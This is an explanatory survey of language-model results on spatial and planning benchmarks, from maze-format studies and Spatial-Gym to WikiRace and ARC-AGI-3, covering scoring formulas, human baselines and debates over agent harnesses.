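(1,2)-(2,2)   (3,1)-(3,2)   (2,2)-(2,3)   (4,2)-(4,3)   (1,4)-(2,4)
```

The only route goes right once, down three times and right twice. Most people would find it faster in the grid than in the list. But a language model receives the grid as a single line of tokens, in which the square below (2,2) comes a row later. To check whether it can move down, the model has to work out which symbol is second in the next row. With the list, it only has to find the links that mention (2,2). CogEval's descriptions of rooms and doors were lists of this kind.

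A model may also combine several characters into one token, so that the columns no longer line up. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six kinds of grid puzzle, such as drawing a single closed loop. Accuracy rose on most of them when every row took up the same number of tokens. But the best spacing depends on the task. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), removing the spaces between letters helped models with one grid task but made them worse at finding words, apparently because the letters merged into tokens that didn't match the words.

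*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared grids and lists directly. The table shows the percentage of 5 × 5 mazes that four small or inexpensive models solved, with and without an instruction to reason before answering.

| Model | List, with reasoning | Grid, with reasoning | List, without | Grid, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 8 | 34 |
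| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Three of the models did far better with the list, but only when they reasoned first. Without the instruction to do so, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the grid. The list seems to help mainly when a model follows the links one by one before answering.

These scores probably understate what the models could do. The mazes contain loops, so several routes can reach the exit, but an answer counted only if it exactly matched one reference route. GPT-5-mini solved 30% of the 5 × 5 mazes from the list, yet in a separate test it correctly answered every question about distances in such mazes. To do that, it would probably have needed to be able to find routes through most of them.

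*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) used stricter mazes, each with exactly one route, and also found that the input format matters, though not for every model. On the smaller mazes, DeepSeek-V3 solved 70% from a list of open squares, 30% from a character grid and 5% from an image. GPT-4o solved 15% from the list and 14% from the grid.

### Spatial-Gym: a route that has to obey rules

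*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Spatial-Gym, which makes the route easy to find but adds rules about its shape. Its 500 test puzzles come from *SPaRC* (2025), a benchmark modelled on the video game *The Witness*. The player draws a line that follows the edges of a grid's squares from a start to an exit without crossing itself. Symbols in the grid may require the line to pass through certain dots, run along exactly two sides of one square, or separate the red squares from the blue ones.

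Some of these rules are joint constraints, like the budget for a trip, because they apply to the line as a whole. A line made entirely of legal moves can still break one by leaving a red square and a blue square in the same area.

Kaesberg and colleagues tested eight models in three ways. In the one-shot version, the model writes out the whole path. In the step-by-step version, it chooses one move at a time from a list of legal moves and sees the updated grid after each. The third version also lets the model undo moves. The best model solved 16.0% of the puzzles in the step-by-step version, while people working in a similar way solved 98.0%.

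The model that scored 16.0% was GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The other seven were also open-weight models, most of them with 50 billion parameters or fewer. Kaesberg and colleagues tested no leading commercial model, so the 16.0% is weak evidence of how well frontier models do on these puzzles. GPT-OSS 120B itself did better when it wrote the whole path at once, solving 21.6% of the same puzzles.

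OLMo 3.1 32B, the second-best model, also did worse step by step, falling from 16.2% to 11.4%. Weaker models tended to improve. Qwen 3 32B rose from 5.2% to 10.6%, largely because it no longer had to write out a path in the correct format. Formatting errors had caused more than half of the failures in the one-shot version. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that the stronger models did worse because choosing one move at a time drew their attention away from the whole path. They also consider that long records might have confused the models, or that the models had memorised solutions in the one-shot format. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

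The researchers added two simple programs to see how much of the difficulty came from finding the exit. One moves at random, and the other, A*, takes the shortest open path to the exit and ignores the remaining rules.

| System | Reached the exit (%) | Solved the puzzle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 31 | 2.4 |
| A* | 100 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, step by step | 85 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, with undo | 94 | 10.2 |

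A* always reaches the exit but rarely solves the puzzle, so most of the difficulty comes from the rules. When GPT-OSS 120B could undo moves, it reached the exit more often but solved fewer puzzles. Models took shorter paths when they could undo moves, and Kaesberg and colleagues think these paths left out detours that the rules required. The weaker models undid moves often and improved slightly, while the stronger ones rarely undid any.

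### SnorkelSpatial: following moves that are already given

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* is also set on a grid. Its 330 text problems describe a board with a few particles on it. Both the particles and the board can move and turn, and the board carries the particles with it. After 10 to 200 of these actions, the model has to say where a particle is or which way it is facing. GPT-5.4 scored 99%, and Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark.

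In a shortened sample problem, one particle faces south. It moves backward, another particle turns, and the whole board rotates by 180 degrees, so the first particle now faces north. The problems supply every action, so even the longer ones test only execution and state tracking. In Spatial-Gym, by contrast, the model gets the current state at every step and has to find the actions itself.

The gap comes partly from the difference in design and partly from the choice of models. GPT-OSS 120B, which is on both leaderboards, scored 52.7% on SnorkelSpatial, well above its Spatial-Gym scores but far below GPT-5.4's 99%. If SnorkelSpatial had included only open-weight models like those in Spatial-Gym, it would look unsolved too. A frontier model might also do much better than 16.0% on Spatial-Gym, but we can't tell how much better from its SnorkelSpatial score, because tracking moves doesn't require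 finding them.

### Reusing a distance

Li and colleagues tested whether models reuse what they have already worked out about a maze. They gave each model a maze as a list of links and asked four questions about which squares were closer together. The fourth question repeated the first.

When a question was repeated, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini usually redid the whole calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognized the repeated question and referred to its earlier analysis, but its first answers were about as accurate as random guessing. Its accuracy was exactly the same both times at every maze size, so it seems to have been reusing guesses.

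Li and colleagues conclude that models treat each question separately instead of building up knowledge of the maze. That describes what most of the models wrote, but a model could have a good map and still recalculate to check its answer. Recalculating is wasteful but isn't an error, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate the second time at every maze size, rising from 78% to 92% on 7 × 7 mazes, for example.

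Another test was meant to show whether models combine earlier results. It asks three questions about a maze's corners and centre:

1. Is the top-left corner closer to the centre than to the top-right corner?
2. Is the bottom-right corner closer to the centre than to the bottom-left corner?
3. Is the top-right corner closer to the bottom-left corner than to the centre?

In all four models, accuracy on the third question was within three percentage points of the average for the first two. Li and colleagues had expected a model that combined its results to do better on the third. But neither distance in the third question appears in the first two, so a model would have something to reuse only if it had also explored other routes from the centre. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence against the models having a map.

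The scores on large mazes are also hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect on these true-or-false questions in 5 × 5 mazes but scored only 4% in 9 × 9 mazes. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of the model's answers in the larger mazes were probably missing or unreadable.

### From one junction to a whole maze

In a June 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues tried to find out which part of navigation fails as mazes grow. They used 1,050 mazes, from 3 × 3 to 30 × 30 squares, but only three older chat models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek-V3 did best, solving 96% of the smallest mazes, 6% at 10 × 10 and none of the larger ones.

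The models could still answer single questions about mazes they couldn't solve. GPT-4o solved no 10 × 10 mazes, but it identified the right general direction 76% of the time and the right branch at a junction 62% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. The models could also list the open squares in a row almost perfectly at every maze size, so the length of the description wasn't the main obstacle.

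Small errors adding up can explain most of the collapse. Across the three models, accuracy on single questions about junctions was 48% at 10 × 10, and a route had about 5.5 junctions. The chance of getting them all right is

$$0.48^{5.5} \approx 0.02,$$

which matches the 2% of mazes that the models solved.

Jiang and colleagues argue that something else goes wrong, because models chose correctly less often at junctions during a route than when asked about a junction separately. Accuracy fell from 48% to 30% in 10 × 10 mazes and from 40% to 12% in 30 × 30 mazes. But if models had a 30% chance of choosing correctly at every junction, they would have solved only about 0.1% of the 10 × 10 mazes. More likely, many of the bad choices came after a model had lost its place. As mazes grew from 3 × 3 to 20 × 20, the share of moves to non-adjacent squares rose from 8% to 38%.

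The models' first mistake was usually a wrong turn at a junction or a misreading of nearby squares, and rarely a wrong general direction. Models that entered a dead end almost never backed out. Jiang and colleagues added a program that walked along corridors and returned from dead ends, so the model only had to choose at junctions. With it, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 2% to 94% at 7 × 7 and from zero to 70% at 15 × 15, but was near zero at 30 × 30.

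The program accounts for much of GPT-4o's success. In the 15 × 15 mazes it solved, GPT-4o made about 115 decisions per maze, and the program brought it back from 22 dead ends. Choosing at random would also solve some mazes with that help. When Jiang and colleagues removed the automatic retreat and stopped telling the model that it was at a junction, GPT-4o solved only 8% of the 7 × 7 mazes, with about as many decisions.

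### Finding a way through Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game in which players get from one Wikipedia page to another, such as from "Banana" to "Ferrari", by following links. There are no distances or compass directions between pages, so a player has to guess which link leads towards the target based on what the pages are about.

The model sees the title of the current page, up to 50 links, the target and a list of pages already visited. It has 30 moves. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 links in easy games, 5 or 6 in medium ones and 7 or 8 in hard ones. The table shows win rates for some of the models.

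| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0 | 56.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 50.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |

The hard set has only 100 games, and GPT-5.2 won just five fewer than GPT-5. On a separate, easier set of games from a public website, people won 98.5%, while the three models tested won all of them with fewer unnecessary moves. Ziomek and colleagues have no human score for the hard games, many of which may be difficult for people too.

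The models usually began sensibly, by moving from an obscure page to a broad one with many links, such as "France". They had trouble when their first plan failed. In one hard game, Gemini 3 had to reach Rojhuwas, a village in the Indian district of Rewari. It reached the page for Rewari, then spent most of its remaining moves going back and forth between that page and the one for Bawal, a subdivision of the district, reasoning each time that the other page should list the village.

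Gemini 3 revisited at least one page in 86% of its hard games and won only 10% of those. It won all the rest. In the games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, the models nearly always detected that they were looping but often continued anyway. This looks like a failure to replan, though loops are also partly a result of not finding the target, since a player who searches for 30 moves without finding it will probably return to some page.

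The setup may also encourage repetition, because the prompt lists the pages visited but not the model's earlier reasoning or the links it passed over. A model that returns to a page therefore has to reason about it from scratch. Among models without reasoning training, those that were better at judging whether one page linked to another won more games. Reasoning models' win rates were up to 20 percentage points higher than this ability would predict, which Ziomek and colleagues attribute to better planning.

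### What stronger models can do

In most of the maze tests above, the models that failed were small or already old, and stronger models have done much better. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 found a shortest route, or correctly said there was none, in 96 of 100. Navigating from images is a separate problem, but the models generally converted these pictures into text grids and then searched them square by square.

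When Rodríguez Salgado supplied the correct text grid, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 31% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 80%. Most of their earlier failures came from misreading the picture rather than from failing to find the route. Character grids evidently confuse strong models less than they seemed to confuse the small ones.

However, the model has to write a lot to carry out the search. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 of the 100 mazes, and on ten larger 20 × 20 mazes, it ran into its token limit and solved four. Rodríguez Salgado argues that people don't understand space this way, since they can often trace a route by eye. That is a fair point about how models work, though a model can still solve a maze by searching correctly.

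Results on other text tests are similar. On the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. The models that still struggle with ordinary mazes described in text are mainly older and smaller ones, at least when the maze is small enough to search within the token limit.

The evidence is less settled for puzzles with rules about the whole route. Maniparambil and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did best on the hard puzzles in TopoBench, where it scored 24%, and that no model solved a closed-loop puzzle above the easy level. They didn't test the larger commercial models. LLM-WikiRace is better evidence of a weakness near the frontier, because Gemini 3.1 was one of the strongest models of early 2026 and lost 71 of its 100 hard games. The published results don't include GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

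## March to May 2026: unfamiliar games and scores below one per cent

The mazes and block puzzles came with a list of legal moves, the effect of each move and the goal. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides none of these. It consists of 135 turn-based games that ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". Before planning a solution, the player has to discover the function that gives the result of each action ($T$ in the parcel errand) and the condition that the final state has to meet.

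The foundation's co-founder François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. In that version and its successor, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. The foundation came to suspect that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. For example, Gemini 3's reasoning on one puzzle used the benchmark's mapping from numbers to colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Games that are unlike one another and mostly secret are harder to prepare for.

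### Learning a game by playing it

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so the games rely only on basic knowledge of objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

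The games have codes instead of titles, because a title might contain a clue. In cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. The player has to work out that the container's orientation decides where the paint goes, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. This takes no special knowledge, but a player who presses keys without forming a theory is unlikely to make much progress.

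Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed first levels to be easier to win by chance. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level about once in 355 tries.

The foundation published 25 of the games, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). Another 55 are semi-private, meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for a prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

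### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and had about ten of them try each game. They had never seen the games and got one attempt at each, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a firm limit of 30. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

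A game qualified if at least two people completed all its levels. The foundation sent the others back for revision or dropped them. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the foundation selected them, and it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. If each player had only a one-in-five chance of finishing a game, at least two players in a group of ten would still finish it about 62% of the time.

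ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. They add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80.

These figures understate how well people played. In bp35, eight of the players who didn't finish still completed six to eight of the nine levels. Across all the candidate games, half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people must have given up long before the time limit. Players earned $5 for each game they finished, so moving on to an easier one made sense. However, the foundation excluded people who raced through games with little effort, which raised the success rate.

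### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the length of the model's reasoning does not affect the count.

Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the number of actions the model takes to complete it. The level score is

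$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

and a level the model doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term is a weighted average in which level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The second is the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a model cannot make up for unfinished levels by rushing through the early ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

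Take a game with five levels, whose weights add up to 15. A model that completes all five in twice the human number of actions gets $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$ on each, so it scores 25%. If it completes only the first four at that rate, it scores

$$\frac{(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) \times 0.25}{15} \approx 16.7\%.$$

| Levels completed (of five) | Actions compared with the baseline | Game score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | the same | 100 |
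| All five | twice as many | 25 |
| All five | five times as many | 4 |
| First four | the same | 66.7 |
| First four | twice as many | 16.7 |
| First one | the same | 6.7 |

The text of the technical report gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, but its equation applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. Two papers on agents for these games, *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), report that the official scoring program applies the limit after squaring, as in the formula above. The discrepancy affects only models faster than the human baseline, and none of the early models came close to that.

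The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. This is true for the level itself, but the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also cannot attempt level 3, which it might have solved.

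### The launch scores

No model reached 1% on the semi-private games. The scores The Decoder reported at launch in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* differ slightly from those in the revised technical report of 20 April, which came out after the scoring changed.

| Model | March (%) | April (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | 0.40 |
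| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The new scoring was more lenient, so it can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell. The order of the models also changed, and differences of a few tenths of a point evidently mean little.

These models had done well on other planning tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had roughly matched the best classical planner, and Claude Opus 4.6 had made the most money in the simulated startup. Both tests gave the model its available actions and its goal at the start.

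Squaring makes small scores hard to interpret, but the cut-off limits how many completed levels a small score can represent. Every completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, because a model slow enough to earn less would have been stopped. A total of 0.50% therefore means that Claude Opus 4.6 completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight, and probably far fewer. In games with six levels, a model that finished only the first level of each at human speed would have scored 4.8%.

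### Three ways to misunderstand a game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published at the beginning of May, examined 160 runs by two newer models. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. For the study, the foundation wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

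The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern, and it scored zero. In another game, cn04, it correctly identified at step 23 that it had to rotate a shape and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was mistaking changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

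Models also mistook the games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 interpreted ls20, a game about combining keys, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Other runs contained references to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. The models based their understanding of the whole game on a superficial resemblance, then used up their actions testing moves that made sense only in the other game. This differs from GPT-4's failure at block-stacking, which occurred when the familiar words were removed.

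The third failure was winning a level without learning why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions. It played on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported the active character, which happened to work on that level. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on ka59. The game has seven levels, so the first carries one twenty-eighth of the weight, and the score for that level must have been about 0.57. That implies a human baseline of 28 actions. Opus 4.7 therefore played the first level fairly efficiently, and its misunderstanding of the game became clear only on the next level. This supports the decision to give later levels more weight.

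In ar25, Opus 4.7 recognized by step 4 that its movements were mirrored, and it completed the first level. At step 227, on the second level, it discovered that it could also move the axis of the mirror. It then abandoned this correct idea and invented rules about punching holes. Its score of 0.15% means that it took a little over four times the baseline number of actions on the first level.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but it didn't commit to it. In ar25, for instance, it described the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but never used them to make a plan.

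Most of these are failures to learn the rules, which occur before any planning. Losing the rule about the mirror is more like a failure of memory, and the harness may have contributed to it because, as OpenAI pointed out in July, it discarded a model's private reasoning after every action.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence. The foundation gave no figures for how often each failure occurred. It also took GPT-5.5's explanations from separate runs that prompted the model to describe its thinking, because the standard test didn't return its reasoning. GPT-5.5 may have played differently in the scored runs. As with the wrong answers about videos of rooms, a model's explanation may not match how it chose its moves.

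### The case for testing models without special help

The official test gives every model no tools and the same short prompt, which tells it that it is playing a game and should try to win. The foundation wants to measure how a model performs on tasks nobody prepared it for, and a harness designed for these games would contain some of its designer's understanding of them. To illustrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

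A less extreme example comes from a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, on which it had scored zero without the harness. On bp35 it scored zero with or without the harness. Two games are a small sample, but they show that a harness's effect can vary enormously between games.

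The Duke result doesn't establish the second conclusion the foundation draws from it, that models have no trouble reading the games. Models receive the games as text, while people see a picture. The Duke harness let the model run Python code to extract information from earlier screens, so the model's success doesn't show that it could read the screens without code. The 160 runs are better evidence for the foundation's conclusion, because in many of them the models correctly described what their actions had changed.

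If the test counted only completed levels, it would reward players for trying a great many actions, which is mainly how the two best entries won levels in a trial competition in the summer of 2025. First place, with 12.58%, went to a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. A lenient efficiency score would also reward this kind of search. Without squaring, a player who needed twice the human number of actions would still get half marks. The formula is inspired by a measure in robot navigation that gives more credit for shorter routes.

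But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the models weren't told that the number of actions affected their score, so a model might reasonably try a few extra moves to confirm a rule. According to ARC Prize, people got the same information as the models, so this is a weakness of the measure more than a bias against AI.

According to The Decoder, Chollet defends the design by arguing that ordinary people can play these games without instructions, so a general intelligence shouldn't need custom prompts or tools either. The LessWrong user momom2 replied in *momom2's shortform* that refusing to allow a harness was like refusing to let models reason step by step on the first ARC-AGI. The foundation partly agrees. It keeps a separate leaderboard for models with harnesses, and expects the best general ideas from those harnesses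 to become part of the models, as step-by-step reasoning did.

Chollet's argument is strong against instructions written for these particular games but weaker against general-purpose memory. The people in the testing centre could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while a model that loses its reasoning after every move cannot. In July, OpenAI roughly tripled a newer model's score on the public games by changing only how the model kept its memory.

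### Which humans set the baseline?

At the launch, the foundation contrasted the 100% of games that people could solve with the models' scores below 1%. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, whereas the models' scores measure how efficiently they played. A person who finished every game in twice the baseline number of actions would count towards the 100%, but would score 25% by the models' standard.

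The original baseline, the second-best player on each level, made this worse. On 14 April, the foundation replaced it with the median player and raised the maximum score for each level from 100% to 115%. It had found that luck could decide the result on at least one level, where an early, uninformed choice could rule out the shortest solution. The old limit also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. The foundation reports that the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

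It republished 15 of the public games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* calculates that their combined baseline rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. Because the scoring uses squaring, a level whose baseline rises by 11.3% earns about 24% more for the same number of actions. That makes little difference to a model near zero, but it would raise a score of 40% to almost 50%.

Even the new baseline counts only people who complete a level, so it doesn't represent the typical person who tries a game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains that the third-best player sets the baseline whether four or five people complete the level. On the last level of bp35, the baseline therefore comes from the two players out of 14 who completed it. The baseline increasingly reflects people who are good at the game on later levels, which also carry the most weight.

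OpenAI estimated from the published records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. momom2 had estimated 40% to 80% from the charts in the technical report. OpenAI's own models were doing badly, so it had an interest in a low human score, but its figure is plausible. A player who completed four out of five levels with 25% more actions than the baseline would score only 43%, though most people would say that the player had understood the game.

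momom2 called the contrast between people and models "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. That goes too far. The foundation published the formula and the human records, and no reasonable change to the formula would have brought the launch models near the average person. A model that completed at most an eighth of the weighted levels would have scored no more than 12.5% even if it had got full marks for every level it finished.

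momom2's other objection is sounder, that the measure tells us most about models that are already close to human performance. A model that completed a tenth of the weighted levels just before the cut-off would score 0.4%, almost the same as a model that completed none. Progress of that kind would hardly register, and then scores would climb steeply once models began to finish later levels efficiently. They did climb steeply. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September with the foundation's standard harness.

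## July to December 2026: memory, code and newer models in the same games

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI suspected that the harness was at fault and reran the 25 public games with two changes to how the model kept its memory. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

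### What the harness threw away

In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned privately before choosing each action. On the next turn it could see its earlier moves and any brief notes beside them, but not the reasoning. *Retained reasoning* keeps that reasoning available on later turns.

This matters because a plan is mostly about actions that haven't happened yet. In the parcel errand, a notepad listing only past actions would show that the man had drawn cash, but not that he needed it for a customs fee. He would have to work out the errand again at every stop, and might reach a different plan each time. OpenAI found that the model thought for less time before each action once it could see its earlier reasoning.

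The second change was *compaction*, which replaces old messages with a summary. The official harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen in these games has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens. The human baseline for the public games averages about 56 actions per level, so a model that took as many actions would lose the beginning of a typical level before finishing it, along with everything from earlier levels. With compaction, the exact screens are still lost, but the summary can keep a rule such as "this key rotates the container".

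OpenAI published no score for either setting alone, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The company also had an obvious interest in the result. But the model and the games stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the official score understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. In one game where no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol now completed all six levels.

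François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and costs.

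ARC Prize now tests models in two ways, according to its testing policy. The *standard harness* is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The *provider adapter* uses a company's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Neither gives the model code tools by default.

### Writing the rules as a program

Outside developers had meanwhile made much bigger changes than adjusting memory settings. Zeng and Wang's team built Schema, a harness that makes a model write down each game's rules as a program. The model first decides which cells form objects and which of their properties to track. Then it writes code to predict how each action changes them. In the parcel errand's notation, this code is a guess at $T(s, a)$. The harness checks the code against every move recorded so far, and the model revises it when a prediction is wrong. Once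 the program fits the recorded moves, the model can use it to search for a plan and then try that plan in the real game.

The score counts only moves in the real game, so trying a thousand moves in the program doesn't affect it. This is a bit like having a language model write a block puzzle in PDDL for a classical planner, except that here nobody has told the model the rules.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For both figures, the team reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model (or with more reasoning, in GPT-5.6 Sol's case) and kept the better result. The human testers got one attempt.

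Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether maintaining a program of the game's rules helps an agent, or whether a good model with access to Python would manage without one. The paper compared four versions of one agent, built on OpenAI's Codex software. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program of the rules, the third had to simplify that program from time to time, and the fourth had to check it against the recorded screens. All four continued a single conversation throughout a game and could run Python, so even the first could write code.

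The version that checked its program always performed best, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Merely having to maintain a program didn't reliably help. At both levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did better with only a written description than with a program as well. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort completed every public level with only the written description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Strong models apparently don't need the elaborate procedure, though checking made success possible at lower effort. Rodionov ran each combination only once, so small differences between versions may be luck.

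Many other developers posted results. The table shows some of the entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The scores are self-reported and are for the public games.

| System | How it works | Score (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | One continuous conversation per game; can have a second agent build a program of the rules | 100.0 | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Must show that a proposed rule explains past moves before acting on it | 99.9 | $654 |
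| NOOA (Nvidia) | Writes reusable code and keeps what it learns in memory or files | 85.1 | $332 |
| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another writes and tests a program of the game | 78.4 | $1,040 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents with fixed roles share a workspace and a program of the rules | 38.1 | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw | General agent software with memory and code tools | 5.2 | $2,912 |

These systems ran on different models at different times, so the table doesn't rank the harnesses. It does show that code and memory don't guarantee good results. The foundation ran the OpenClaw test itself in May, and *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.7.

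Nvidia later announced a score of 100% with another system, AVO. *Kepler* (2026), a paper on a similar harness, cites Nvidia's post. According to *Debunking Benchmark Hype*, AVO supervises a long-running agent, maintaining its state, managing its context and recovering from failures. The score is almost certainly for the public games, because outside developers can't run the private ones.

Another approach keeps the whole history outside the model and lets the model look things up. Strands Agents' software scored 99.95% on the public games this way, and its agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Strands Agents cites research in which an agent with such a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness, with similar scores. Unlike a summary, the log loses nothing, but it helps only if the model searches for the right things.

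Bedi (2026), a developer, separated learning the rules from using them by giving Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, the manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% on the public games. Playing well is evidently much easier once another model has worked out the game. How much easier depends on whether the manuals explained only the rules or also how to beat particular levels.

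### Why the public games count for less

ARC Prize keeps the public scores apart from its own because anyone can study the public games. A developer can watch a harness fail on one of them, fix the problem and try again. The games may also be in the training data of models released after March, as Rodionov points out about GPT-5.6 Sol. On the semi-private games, ARC Prize runs the test and forbids companies to keep the data.

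A high public score can still reflect real skill, since the model in Schema writes its own rules for each game instead of getting them from the harness. But the scores don't measure how well the system would do on games its designers had never seen.

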